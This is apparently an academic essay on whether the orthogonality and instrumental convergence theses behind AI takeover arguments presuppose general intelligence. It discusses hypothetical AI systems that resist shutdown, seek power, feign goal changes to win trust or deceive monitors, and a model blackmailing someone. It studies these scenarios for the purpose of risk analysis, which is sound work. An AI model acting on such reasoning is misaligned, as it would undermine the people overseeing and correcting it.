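# Do the orthogonality and instrumental convergence arguments presuppose general intelligence?

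## The argument for catastrophic risk and the meanings of general intelligence

The best-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe starts from two ideas about goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable system could have almost any goal, so being capable does not ensure that its goal is good. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few things, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Together, these theses suggest that an advanced system with the wrong goal would tend to gather power and resist people who tried to stop it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave both theses their standard wording in 2012, building in part on papers Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008.

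Critics reply that the argument depends on a notion of general intelligence. Some think the notion is confused, while others accept the notion but deny that AI systems have general intelligence. If the argument requires something like human generality, anyone who denies that AI has it can dismiss the argument, at least for now. If it requires only competence at certain tasks, or only the steady pursuit of a goal, a system could be dangerous without being generally intelligent in any sense the critics accept, and their denial would not count against the argument.

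Waiting for agreement about which systems are general is unlikely to help. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports that Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, but it rejects standards of that kind. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) suggests that even human abilities may be too specialized to be called "general". People who disagree this widely are probably using the word to mean different things.

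### The argument in six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The short labels below come from Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

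1. **Possibility.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. **Incentives.** People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
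4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact. Carlsmith has in mind something like a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. **Disempowerment.** This power-seeking grows until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost control over its future.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. The premises include a date mainly to keep the claims concrete, and the reasoning does not depend on it.

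Most of what the argument says about the systems themselves is in the three properties in its first premise. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A thermostat does not do this, and neither does a program that writes an excellent business plan on request but doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does plan in this sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. A strategically aware system can work out, about as well as a person can, what would follow if it had more computing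 power or if someone tried to switch it off.

Carlsmith puts power at the center because it separates this worry from ordinary accidents. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during storms. People may suffer badly, but they can see the problem and fix it. The case changes if the system also hacks into other computers to improve its planning, or resists being taken off the grid, because it is then working against the people trying to correct the mistake.

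Carlsmith's premises do not contain the word "intelligence", and Carlsmith says that very little depends on the term. The capability condition does not require "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), human-level AI or superintelligence. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow" AI too easily conflates a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. This does not fully answer the critics, because a list of tasks that includes science and political strategy may in effect still require generality, and so may a model of the world rich enough for strategic awareness.

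### Where orthogonality and instrumental convergence enter

Neither of Bostrom's theses is one of the six premises. They supply reasons for believing two of them, alignment difficulty and power-seeking.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle occur together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. An extremely intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The phrase "more or less" allows for some odd exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

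Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which he distinguishes from richer ideas of rationality that also require sensible or moral aims. His thesis is about what is possible, and it does not imply that people could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they chose. Orthogonality alone therefore cannot show that alignment is hard. But it does counter the reassuring idea that sufficiently intelligent systems would arrive at decent goals on their own, which would seriously undermine the third premise if it were true.

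The instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this is true for many different goals and in many different circumstances. Bostrom concludes that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Survival is one of them, since an agent that continues to exist can keep working toward its goal. Another is keeping its present final goals, because an agent whose goals change will stop working toward the old ones. Carlsmith's list, which follows Bostrom and Omohundro, adds better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources.

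Thorstad points out that Bostrom's sentence makes two claims and infers the second from the first. The first is that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Premises three and four are about what systems will do, so they need the second claim.

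Carlsmith's version is narrower than Bostrom's and starts from systems that already have the three properties. Carlsmith argues that if such a system sometimes plans toward objectives its designers did not intend, we should by default expect it to also seek unintended power on some inputs. Thorstad describes how this supports both premises. Power-seeking is likely because power is useful to agents with many different goals, and alignment is difficult because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

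### Intelligence as performance

Bostrom's thesis refers to levels of intelligence, and researchers have given two kinds of answer to what those levels measure. A useful example for comparing them is a chess engine that learned from millions of games and beats every human player, alongside a child who learned the rules this afternoon and plays badly.

On a performance-based definition, intelligence is how well a system achieves goals or does tasks across many environments, however it came by the ability. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed a large collection of existing definitions into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's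 aim is to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. In chess, the observation might be the position on the board and the reward might be 1 for a win. The agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each next action given everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $\mu$ is one such environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in it. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a long random string usually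 has no description much shorter than itself.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and a plain average over them is not well defined. Legg and Hutter chose this one so that an agent does better, on average, by following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

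Legg and Hutter apply their definition to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its expected reward is very high in chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does poorly everywhere else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program picks up simple regularities in almost any environment. By the same reasoning, the child ranks above the chess engine. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

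The formula does not account for how an agent got its skill. Learning does affect the score, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and it may permanently lose reward while finding out. But an agent whose designers had built in good responses for an enormous number of environments would receive full credit for them. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, since no program computes $K$ for every input. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects, among other things, that a measure over all computable environments is not feasible. Legg and Hutter would grant that it is not a practical test. They offer it as a definition for tests to approximate, and compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, which nobody can fully check either.

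*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still takes this approach, treating human-level general intelligence and superintelligence as regions on Legg and Hutter's continuum, with no sharp thresholds between them. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run, is at the far end and by definition attains the maximum score.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill for a system, by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making it any better at handling unfamiliar situations. People overlook this because a person's skill, unlike a machine's, is good evidence of a broader ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone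 who can do that can probably learn many other skills.

Chollet's leading example in 2019 was OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also describes a lookup table that responds to each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table can master any video game without getting any better at generalizing.

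On an efficiency-based definition, then, intelligence is how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to acquire new skills. Chollet gives two formulas, one for reaching a fixed level of skill and one for reaching the best level of which the system is capable. With the notation slightly simplified, the fixed-level version is

$$I(S) = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in scope} \; \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{D(T,C)}{K_0(T) + X(T,C)} .$$

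The symbols have the following meanings:

- $S$ is the intelligent system, the part that learns, and $I(S)$ is its intelligence. Its product is a "skill program", the part that performs. In the chess example, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished engine is only a skill program.
- $scope$ is the set of tasks under consideration, and $T$ is one task in it.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
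- $C$ is a curriculum, a particular course of situations, responses and feedback. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, and $p(C)$ is the probability of each.
- $D(T,C)$ is generalization difficulty, a number from 0 to 1. Take the shortest program that solves the task, and ask what share of it remains unexplained by the system's starting state together with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
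- $K_0(T)$ stands for priors: the share of that solution already present in the system before training.
- $X(T,C)$ is experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale.

Chollet measures all these shares with the same notion of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. The fraction on the right, the central part of the formula, rises when a system copes with more novelty and falls when the system needs more information to do so.

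In an invented example, the required skill is beginner's chess, meaning making legal moves and not losing pieces needlessly. The child starts with 0.2 of the relevant information, in the form of a general grasp of objects, goals and counting, gains another 0.2 during the afternoon, and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The child's fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The engine's training procedure starts with 0.05 and gains 0.95 over many thousands of games, which cover so many kinds of position that the remaining generalization difficulty is only 0.05. Its fraction is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 0.05, one-thirtieth of the child's.

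The comparison requires the same threshold for both. If the threshold were grandmaster strength, the child would get no credit for an afternoon's lesson. The comparison also favors the child somewhat, since a real child brings years of earlier learning to the board. Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For the same reason, his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of unfamiliar puzzles with colored grids that require little more than the basic knowledge all humans share.

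*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a recent successor, replaces the information measures with a score based on something easier to count, the number of moves a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the benchmark when it needs no more moves than humans do, on average across a private set of environments.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that measuring intelligence by learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning, whereas real learning follows a curve. This seems too strong an objection to Chollet's formula, which adds up all the experience used to reach a threshold, however unevenly the learning went. But it does raise a real difficulty, because one learner may be quicker to reach a modest level and another quicker to reach a high one, so their ranking can depend on where the evaluator sets the threshold. *Definitional alignment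 before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a performance-based definition may be so loose that existing systems pass it trivially, while an efficiency-based one that relies on one class of puzzle may be so tight that it measures a knack for those puzzles.

### Breadth, learning efficiency and reflection on goals

The child is more intelligent than the engine on both definitions, but for different reasons. The engine falls short on Legg and Hutter's definition because it can do only one thing, and on Chollet's because it needed so much data to learn that thing. A system could have either limitation without the other.

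Breadth is the range of situations, actions and consequences that a system can represent and act on, while depth is how well it does a given task. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses, uses the same distinction. The chess engine has great depth and almost no breadth. Breadth is also hard to reduce to a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there are very many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. One model might put a system's general intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. Their point applies to both formulas, since each needs weights. Legg and Hutter base theirs on simplicity, while Chollet openly bases his on human interests and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence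 on one absolute scale.

A definition of general intelligence that required unlimited breadth would exclude humans, because even they are bad at some tasks. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

Learning efficiency is how few attempts or examples a system needs to master something new. Chollet treats it as a separate dimension from scope, and a system can have either without the other. A system might learn grid puzzles from two or three examples but be unable to learn anything else. A giant version of Chollet's lookup table, with dense data on thousands of activities, would perform well across all of them but learn each new one very slowly. The giant table would rank fairly high on Legg and Hutter's measure and near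 the bottom on Chollet's.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) expect a generally intelligent agent to also be able to question its own final goals and revise them for reasons. For example, a person brought up to care only about making paperclips could come to doubt that this was worth devoting a life to. Müller and Cannon contrast general intelligence with instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal without questioning the goal, and object that the argument for catastrophic risk relies on both senses at once.

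Neither formula measures this ability. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment, and all the agent does is collect it. Chollet's formula assumes that the system is trying to solve the task, and Chollet says explicitly that the model does not explain why it would. AIXI would have the greatest possible breadth, and *From AGI to ASI* describes it as more data-efficient than even a superintelligence. Yet Müller and Cannon observe that nothing in its design allows it to revise its reward function. In theory, at least, an agent can have any degree of breadth and learning efficiency without being able to reconsider its goals.

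A critic who says that AI lacks general intelligence may therefore mean that it lacks breadth, learning efficiency or reflection on goals. Each of these claims threatens the argument only if some premise depends on that ability. The later sections examine which of the three abilities each premise needs.

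## Whether any goal can be combined with any level of ability

In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to ends. It doesn't require the ends to be rational, which Bostrom illustrates with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He will accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning and therefore intelligent in the sense the thesis needs.

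In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong thinks that even this use of "intelligence" carries too many connotations. He prefers "efficiency", the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He judges efficiency by whether an agent achieves its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it, so his definition is performance-based, unlike Chollet's learning efficiency.

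The orthogonality thesis sounds more plausible when it is stated in terms of efficiency instead of rationality. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong contrasts "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality", which sounds plausible, with "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task", which sounds ridiculous. Armstrong also borrows an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Someone who believes that reason leads to morality can correctly answer that "efficiency" omits the part of reason that leads there. But the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't need that part, because Carlsmith's capability condition requires only that a system outperform people at tasks that confer power.

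### A claim about what is possible

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. One exception is Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid. Another is an agent that cannot function because its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to consult. Armstrong sets such goals aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

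Armstrong's defense starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. Since no computer could run AIXI, Armstrong imagines giving an agent with AIXI's powers the task of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G as well as possible. The result would be a capable real-world agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to name a G for which even this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society could not build such an agent even with a million years and huge resources.

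The thought experiment is not quite a proof, because it assumes that the designer could succeed, which is the point in dispute. But it does shift the burden to opponents, who now need to name a particular goal and explain why no competent agent could have it.

Even a complete proof that any goal can be combined with any level of ability would not show how common each combination will be. Georges Perec wrote a French novel without the letter e, but almost all French novels contain it. Similarly, a capable system that cares only about paperclips could be possible even if nearly every system people build has tolerable goals. Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is a claim about likelihood and needs separate evidence.

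*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a suitably modest conclusion from the thesis. Training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. So if most possible goals favor a given behavior, nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new system will avoid it. This rules out complacency but doesn't establish how much concern is justified.

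### Weak and strong versions

Bostrom says that goals and intelligence can "freely vary". Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of this claim in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The strong version is that more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

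Their argument against the strong version is that a system can sometimes serve its current goals best by changing them, because the change makes others trust it. Suppose a system promises to reward Alice for her cooperation. To use invented numbers, her cooperation is worth 10 units to the system, and giving the reward would take away 3. Once Alice has cooperated, the system does better by breaking its promise and keeping all 10. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the system gets nothing. If it could visibly rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise counted as a loss of 5 units, it would give the reward. Alice would know this and cooperate, and the system would end up with 7 units.

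Miller and colleagues tell a similar but longer story. A paperclip-maximizing system of roughly human ability realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off and won't believe its promises. It therefore changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later adds human flourishing. By the time it could overpower everyone, it no longer wants to. Only a fairly intelligent system would see the advantage of changing its goals this way, so its intelligence has influenced its goals.

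This works only if other agents can affect the system's prospects and can at least partly observe its goals. Miller and colleagues accept that the thesis holds in full for a system so powerful that it need not worry about how others treat it. But among many closely matched competitors, they expect every system to give up most of its original goals for ones that favor survival, which is not reassuring for people. Bostrom's paper had already allowed for such changes, noting that an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal so that others would trust it.

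The argument for catastrophic risk needs a claim stronger than the weak version but weaker than the strong one. The weak version could be true only because of strange environments that nobody will ever build, whereas the argument needs capability and bad goals to be compatible under the conditions in which companies train and deploy AI. As in the paperclip story, developers can still switch systems off. Unlike in that story, they have no reliable way to read a system's goals, so a system may gain as much by appearing to change its goals as by changing them.

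### Reversing the reward in chess

The simplest support for the thesis comes from a program that isn't generally intelligent. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. After each game it received a positive number for a win or a negative number for a loss, and it used these numbers to adjust a neural network that estimates how promising a position is and which moves deserve a closer look. A search procedure used those estimates to choose moves. Steven Byrnes, in *Response to Blake Richards*, points out that with a different reward the same program would have learned suicide chess, in which players try to get rid of their pieces, and would have pursued that opposite goal with superhuman skill.

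Byrnes offers this as a thought experiment, but its conclusion is reliable because the training procedure uses only the reward number and doesn't depend on whether winning is good. After training on the reversed reward, the network would rate a move that gives away the queen as promising, and the search would explore such moves further.

A chess program that wins from almost any fair position has a goal by Armstrong's informal standard, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. One could object that such a program has no goals at all, but by this standard, a goal can vary freely in a system that plays only one game, learns very inefficiently (AlphaZero needed millions of games) and cannot reflect on its goals.

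The goal of the learning procedure can vary freely here. An engine trained to win would be of little use in a contest where both sides were trying to lose, because it would evaluate positions by the wrong standard. It would have to train again. A finished system's skill can therefore be closely tied to its goal, even though the same learning procedure would have worked equally well for the opposite goal.

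### Goals that a system cannot represent

AlphaZero could aim to win, lose or draw, but not to make paperclips, because nothing in it represents paperclips or anything else outside the board. Bostrom's caveat about simple systems and complicated goals allows for such limits, and he also notes that a system may not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an introductory explainer, adds that systems of very low intelligence may be unable to represent goals, since it is hard to say what it would mean for a rock to have one.

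For the narrowest systems, therefore, "more or less any final goal" is too broad. A program that represents only a chessboard can have goals only about chessboards, while one that also represents factories, money and people can have goals about those things too. The broader program could still have chess as its only goal. If current AI lacks breadth, as critics say, that limits which goals the thesis covers. As breadth grows, the thesis covers more goals, including the ones that worry Bostrom and the goal of protecting people, none of which AlphaZero could have had.

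This picture assumes that understanding the world doesn't pull a system toward particular goals. The main argument for this assumption is that ability can be redirected. A competent person who badly needed money could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes very efficiently. *Orthogonality*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the mental machinery that does this for pay could, in another mind, steer action directly. That mind would make cubes for their own sake and never find them boring, because boredom would play no part in its choices. The argument is persuasive if the machinery would keep working without the motives that normally drive it, which the next group of critics denies.

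### Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, thinks the thesis depends on a mistaken picture of intelligence. *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell 2019) discusses the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate the human population. Mitchell replies that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. Mitchell thinks any machine with general intelligence would also have the common sense, values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist", and that these would restrain it, but admits to having no proof of this.

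According to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell later identified the underlying error as the fallacy that intelligence can be characterized "purely", apart from the goals and limitations of a particular kind of agent. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell adds that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence that waits for people to insert its goals. Mitchell thinks its goals would more likely develop through a social and cultural upbringing, as human goals do.

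In a debate with Russell, Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction, and that one that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the exchange, suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly in the service of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. If so, Mitchell could be right about the word, but a system with Russell's kind of intelligence and not hers would still be dangerous.

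The usual reply to Mitchell is that knowing a value differs from holding it. If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality* suggests that a cube-maximizing system might become better than any human at working out which action is most moral. It could get top marks in a written ethics exam and go on making cubes. Similarly, a skilled con artist knows what the victim wants and how betrayal will feel, and uses that knowledge to choose the lie. Armstrong notes that accomplished scientists have ranged from the very humane, such as Darwin, to Shirō Ishii, whom Armstrong lists among those who did genuine evil.

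Such cases show that understanding does not guarantee concern, but not that concern can be missing altogether, because con artists and cruel scientists usually care about someone, if only themselves, and they grew up among people. Mitchell could say that every known intelligence has had some values. But all those intelligences share an evolutionary history, so they are close to a single case, and intelligence and values need not go together in minds with a different history.

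Chatbots offer a more direct but ambiguous test. Some have encouraged users' delusions, and If Anyone Builds It cites this as a modern example of the gap between understanding and caring. But the chatbots may not have recognized that the users were ill, which would be a failure of understanding. A clearer test would be to show the same model such a conversation and ask whether its replies were harming the user. If it reliably said yes and still gave similar replies in live conversations, ignorance would no longer explain the behavior.

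Armstrong's earlier draft contains an answer to Mitchell that accepts most of her claims about psychology. People threatened with a gun will put their full ability into goals they don't share, and employees do something similar for a salary. Armstrong therefore imagines a program with two parts. One resembles a human mind, and the other is a simple monitor that measures progress toward some target and threatens to erase the first part if progress stops. The combined system pursues the target with human-like intelligence, whatever the first part prefers. This covers only goals that a simple monitor can measure, and a threatened mind might deceive its monitor. But it suggests that even if general intelligence always came with human-like motives, the system as a whole could still pursue something else.

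Mitchell may well be right that nobody will be able to insert goals into a general system. Byrnes agrees that goals would come from a learning process, and argues that nobody knows which training signals would reliably produce the ones people want. On that view, an upbringing could produce the wrong goals, and the inability to insert goals is a reason to expect alignment to be hard.

### Intelligence as value-laden

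The objection has a more technical form in an argument about computation. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins with the number of possibilities that an agent would face if it considered every option. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences. For a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible texts is

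$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}.$$

In any realistic world, an agent cannot examine everything that might be relevant, so it needs a way to ignore nearly all of it. Researchers call this the frame problem.

Heylighen holds that values determine what an intelligent system treats as relevant. Animals evolved to notice food, danger and mates because these mattered for survival, so their knowledge and values developed together. Language models learned what is relevant from human writing and absorbed human values along with the facts. They continue a text by picking likely next words, and in most human writing the ethical continuation is the likely one. A model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production would never propose human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible step. Heylighen argues that a system that judged everything by a single goal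 would face the frame problem again and could not be very intelligent.

Any capable system does need a learned sense of what matters, but the argument then uses "values" in a different sense. A sense of which moves deserve attention is one kind of value, and a view about what is worth achieving is another. AlphaZero has the first kind. It never examines $10^{88}$ sequences, because its network picks out promising moves, which it learned to recognize from a single number at the end of each game. If the reward were reversed, it would learn a different and equally effective filter. The frame problem therefore rules out a maximizer that considers everything, but not one that pursues an odd goal with good heuristics, as chess programs already do.

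The part about language models is stronger because it concerns likelihood. If the cheapest way to build a broad system is to train it on human writing, such systems will probably start out with many human moral habits, and Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build looks doubtful for them. But Heylighen overstates how far this goes. Human writing also contains crime novels, propaganda and histories of massacres, and a model that can continue a sermon can usually continue a villain's speech. Heylighen acknowledges that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values, and that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss with. Heylighen says developers should train models to refuse such steps, but this training would be unnecessary if unethical steps were always implausible to the model.

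There is also a tension within the paper. Heylighen argues that language models take their goals from their users and that reasoning like a human "does not in the least imply a human-like desire for power". The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dismisses the danger on similar grounds: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Both are applying something very like the orthogonality thesis. If ability does not bring a desire for power, it is hard to see why it should bring kindness. The kindness could come from the training data, but then different data could produce something else.

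### Goals and the efficiency-based definition

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that most working definitions of artificial general intelligence describe capability and omit which goals a system pursues. Chollet's formula also omits goals, since it assumes that the system is trying to solve the task. This doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't support it either, because a definition that omits goals can't show that goals vary independently of ability. The ability to learn quickly might still tie a system to particular goals, even though the formula doesn't mention such a link.

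Heylighen's argument suggests that fast learning could limit which goals a system has. A slow learner can find out what matters by trying nearly everything, but a fast one needs strong expectations from the start, and expectations taken from human life might carry human values with them. However, the prior knowledge Chollet describes, such as knowledge of objects and counting, helps a learner work out how the world behaves without giving it a reason to prefer one outcome to another. A fast learner should also be able to work out what people mean from only a few corrections, as Mitchell expects of an intelligent machine, but that would not determine whether it cares.

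The reward can be reversed for a fast learner too. If the child who learned chess this afternoon were told that the aim was now to lose every piece, learning the new game would probably take about as long as learning the old one. The engine's training procedure would need millions of games again, so the child would still be a much more efficient learner.

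## The objection that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Mitchell denies that a general intelligence could have just any goal. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis as long as it concerns instrumental intelligence. They also accept that a superintelligent AI with general intelligence would be out of human control. But they object that the two claims cannot be combined, because "intelligence" has a different meaning in each.

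In their reconstruction, the argument for catastrophic risk has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it. They call this the singularity claim.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. An argument for this fails if a key word changes meaning partway through. For example, "banks lend money" and "the Thames has two banks" don't imply that the Thames has two lenders.

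Müller and Cannon take the singularity claim to be about something like human intelligence, but more of it. They cite Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. People can question their goals, so such an intellect should be able to question its own.

The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, an idea that Müller and Cannon trace to classical decision theory, in which a rational agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

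$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

Here $o$ is a possible outcome, $p(o \mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes action $a$, and $u$ is the agent's utility function, so $u(o)$ is how much the agent values $o$. Evidence changes the probabilities, but the theory takes $u$ as given. Müller and Cannon remark that even theorists of rational choice have barely discussed revising it.

One could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence also applies to general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general mind. The rest of that mind, which can question goals, might still rule some of them out.

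They allow that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. They deny only that the damage would come from superintelligence, and they think the problem of controlling AI would then look quite different.

### Trying to keep one meaning throughout

The argument would be valid if both premises used the same notion of intelligence, so Müller and Cannon try each notion in turn.

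If both premises are about general intelligence, someone must explain why a system that outperforms people at almost everything would keep a goal such as counting grains of sand. Müller and Cannon list four possible explanations: the system cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the result. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

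The human evidence shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals. But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so to refute it, Müller and Cannon would need to show that every general intelligence would abandon bad goals. Their evidence is more relevant to how likely bad goals are, since the only general intelligences we know do reconsider what they want.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go far better than any person, and it threatens nobody. Müller and Cannon think this is because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realizes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and eventually decides to kill everyone to protect its game. Such a computer is dangerous because it considers more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon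 call the set of things an agent treats as relevant its "frame", and they think moving between narrower and wider frames is a mark of general intelligence.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the distinction with an army. A foot soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out, and the problem hardly changes. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI system would have to be more like the general to pose an existential risk. But they see no reason why a system that can decide what is relevant would stop short of realizing that it should reflect on its goals, and they write that the "line seems to be arbitrary".

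They make the line visible with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved AlphaGo that cares only about winning. Defenders of the argument suppose that four thoughts are accessible to it:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances.
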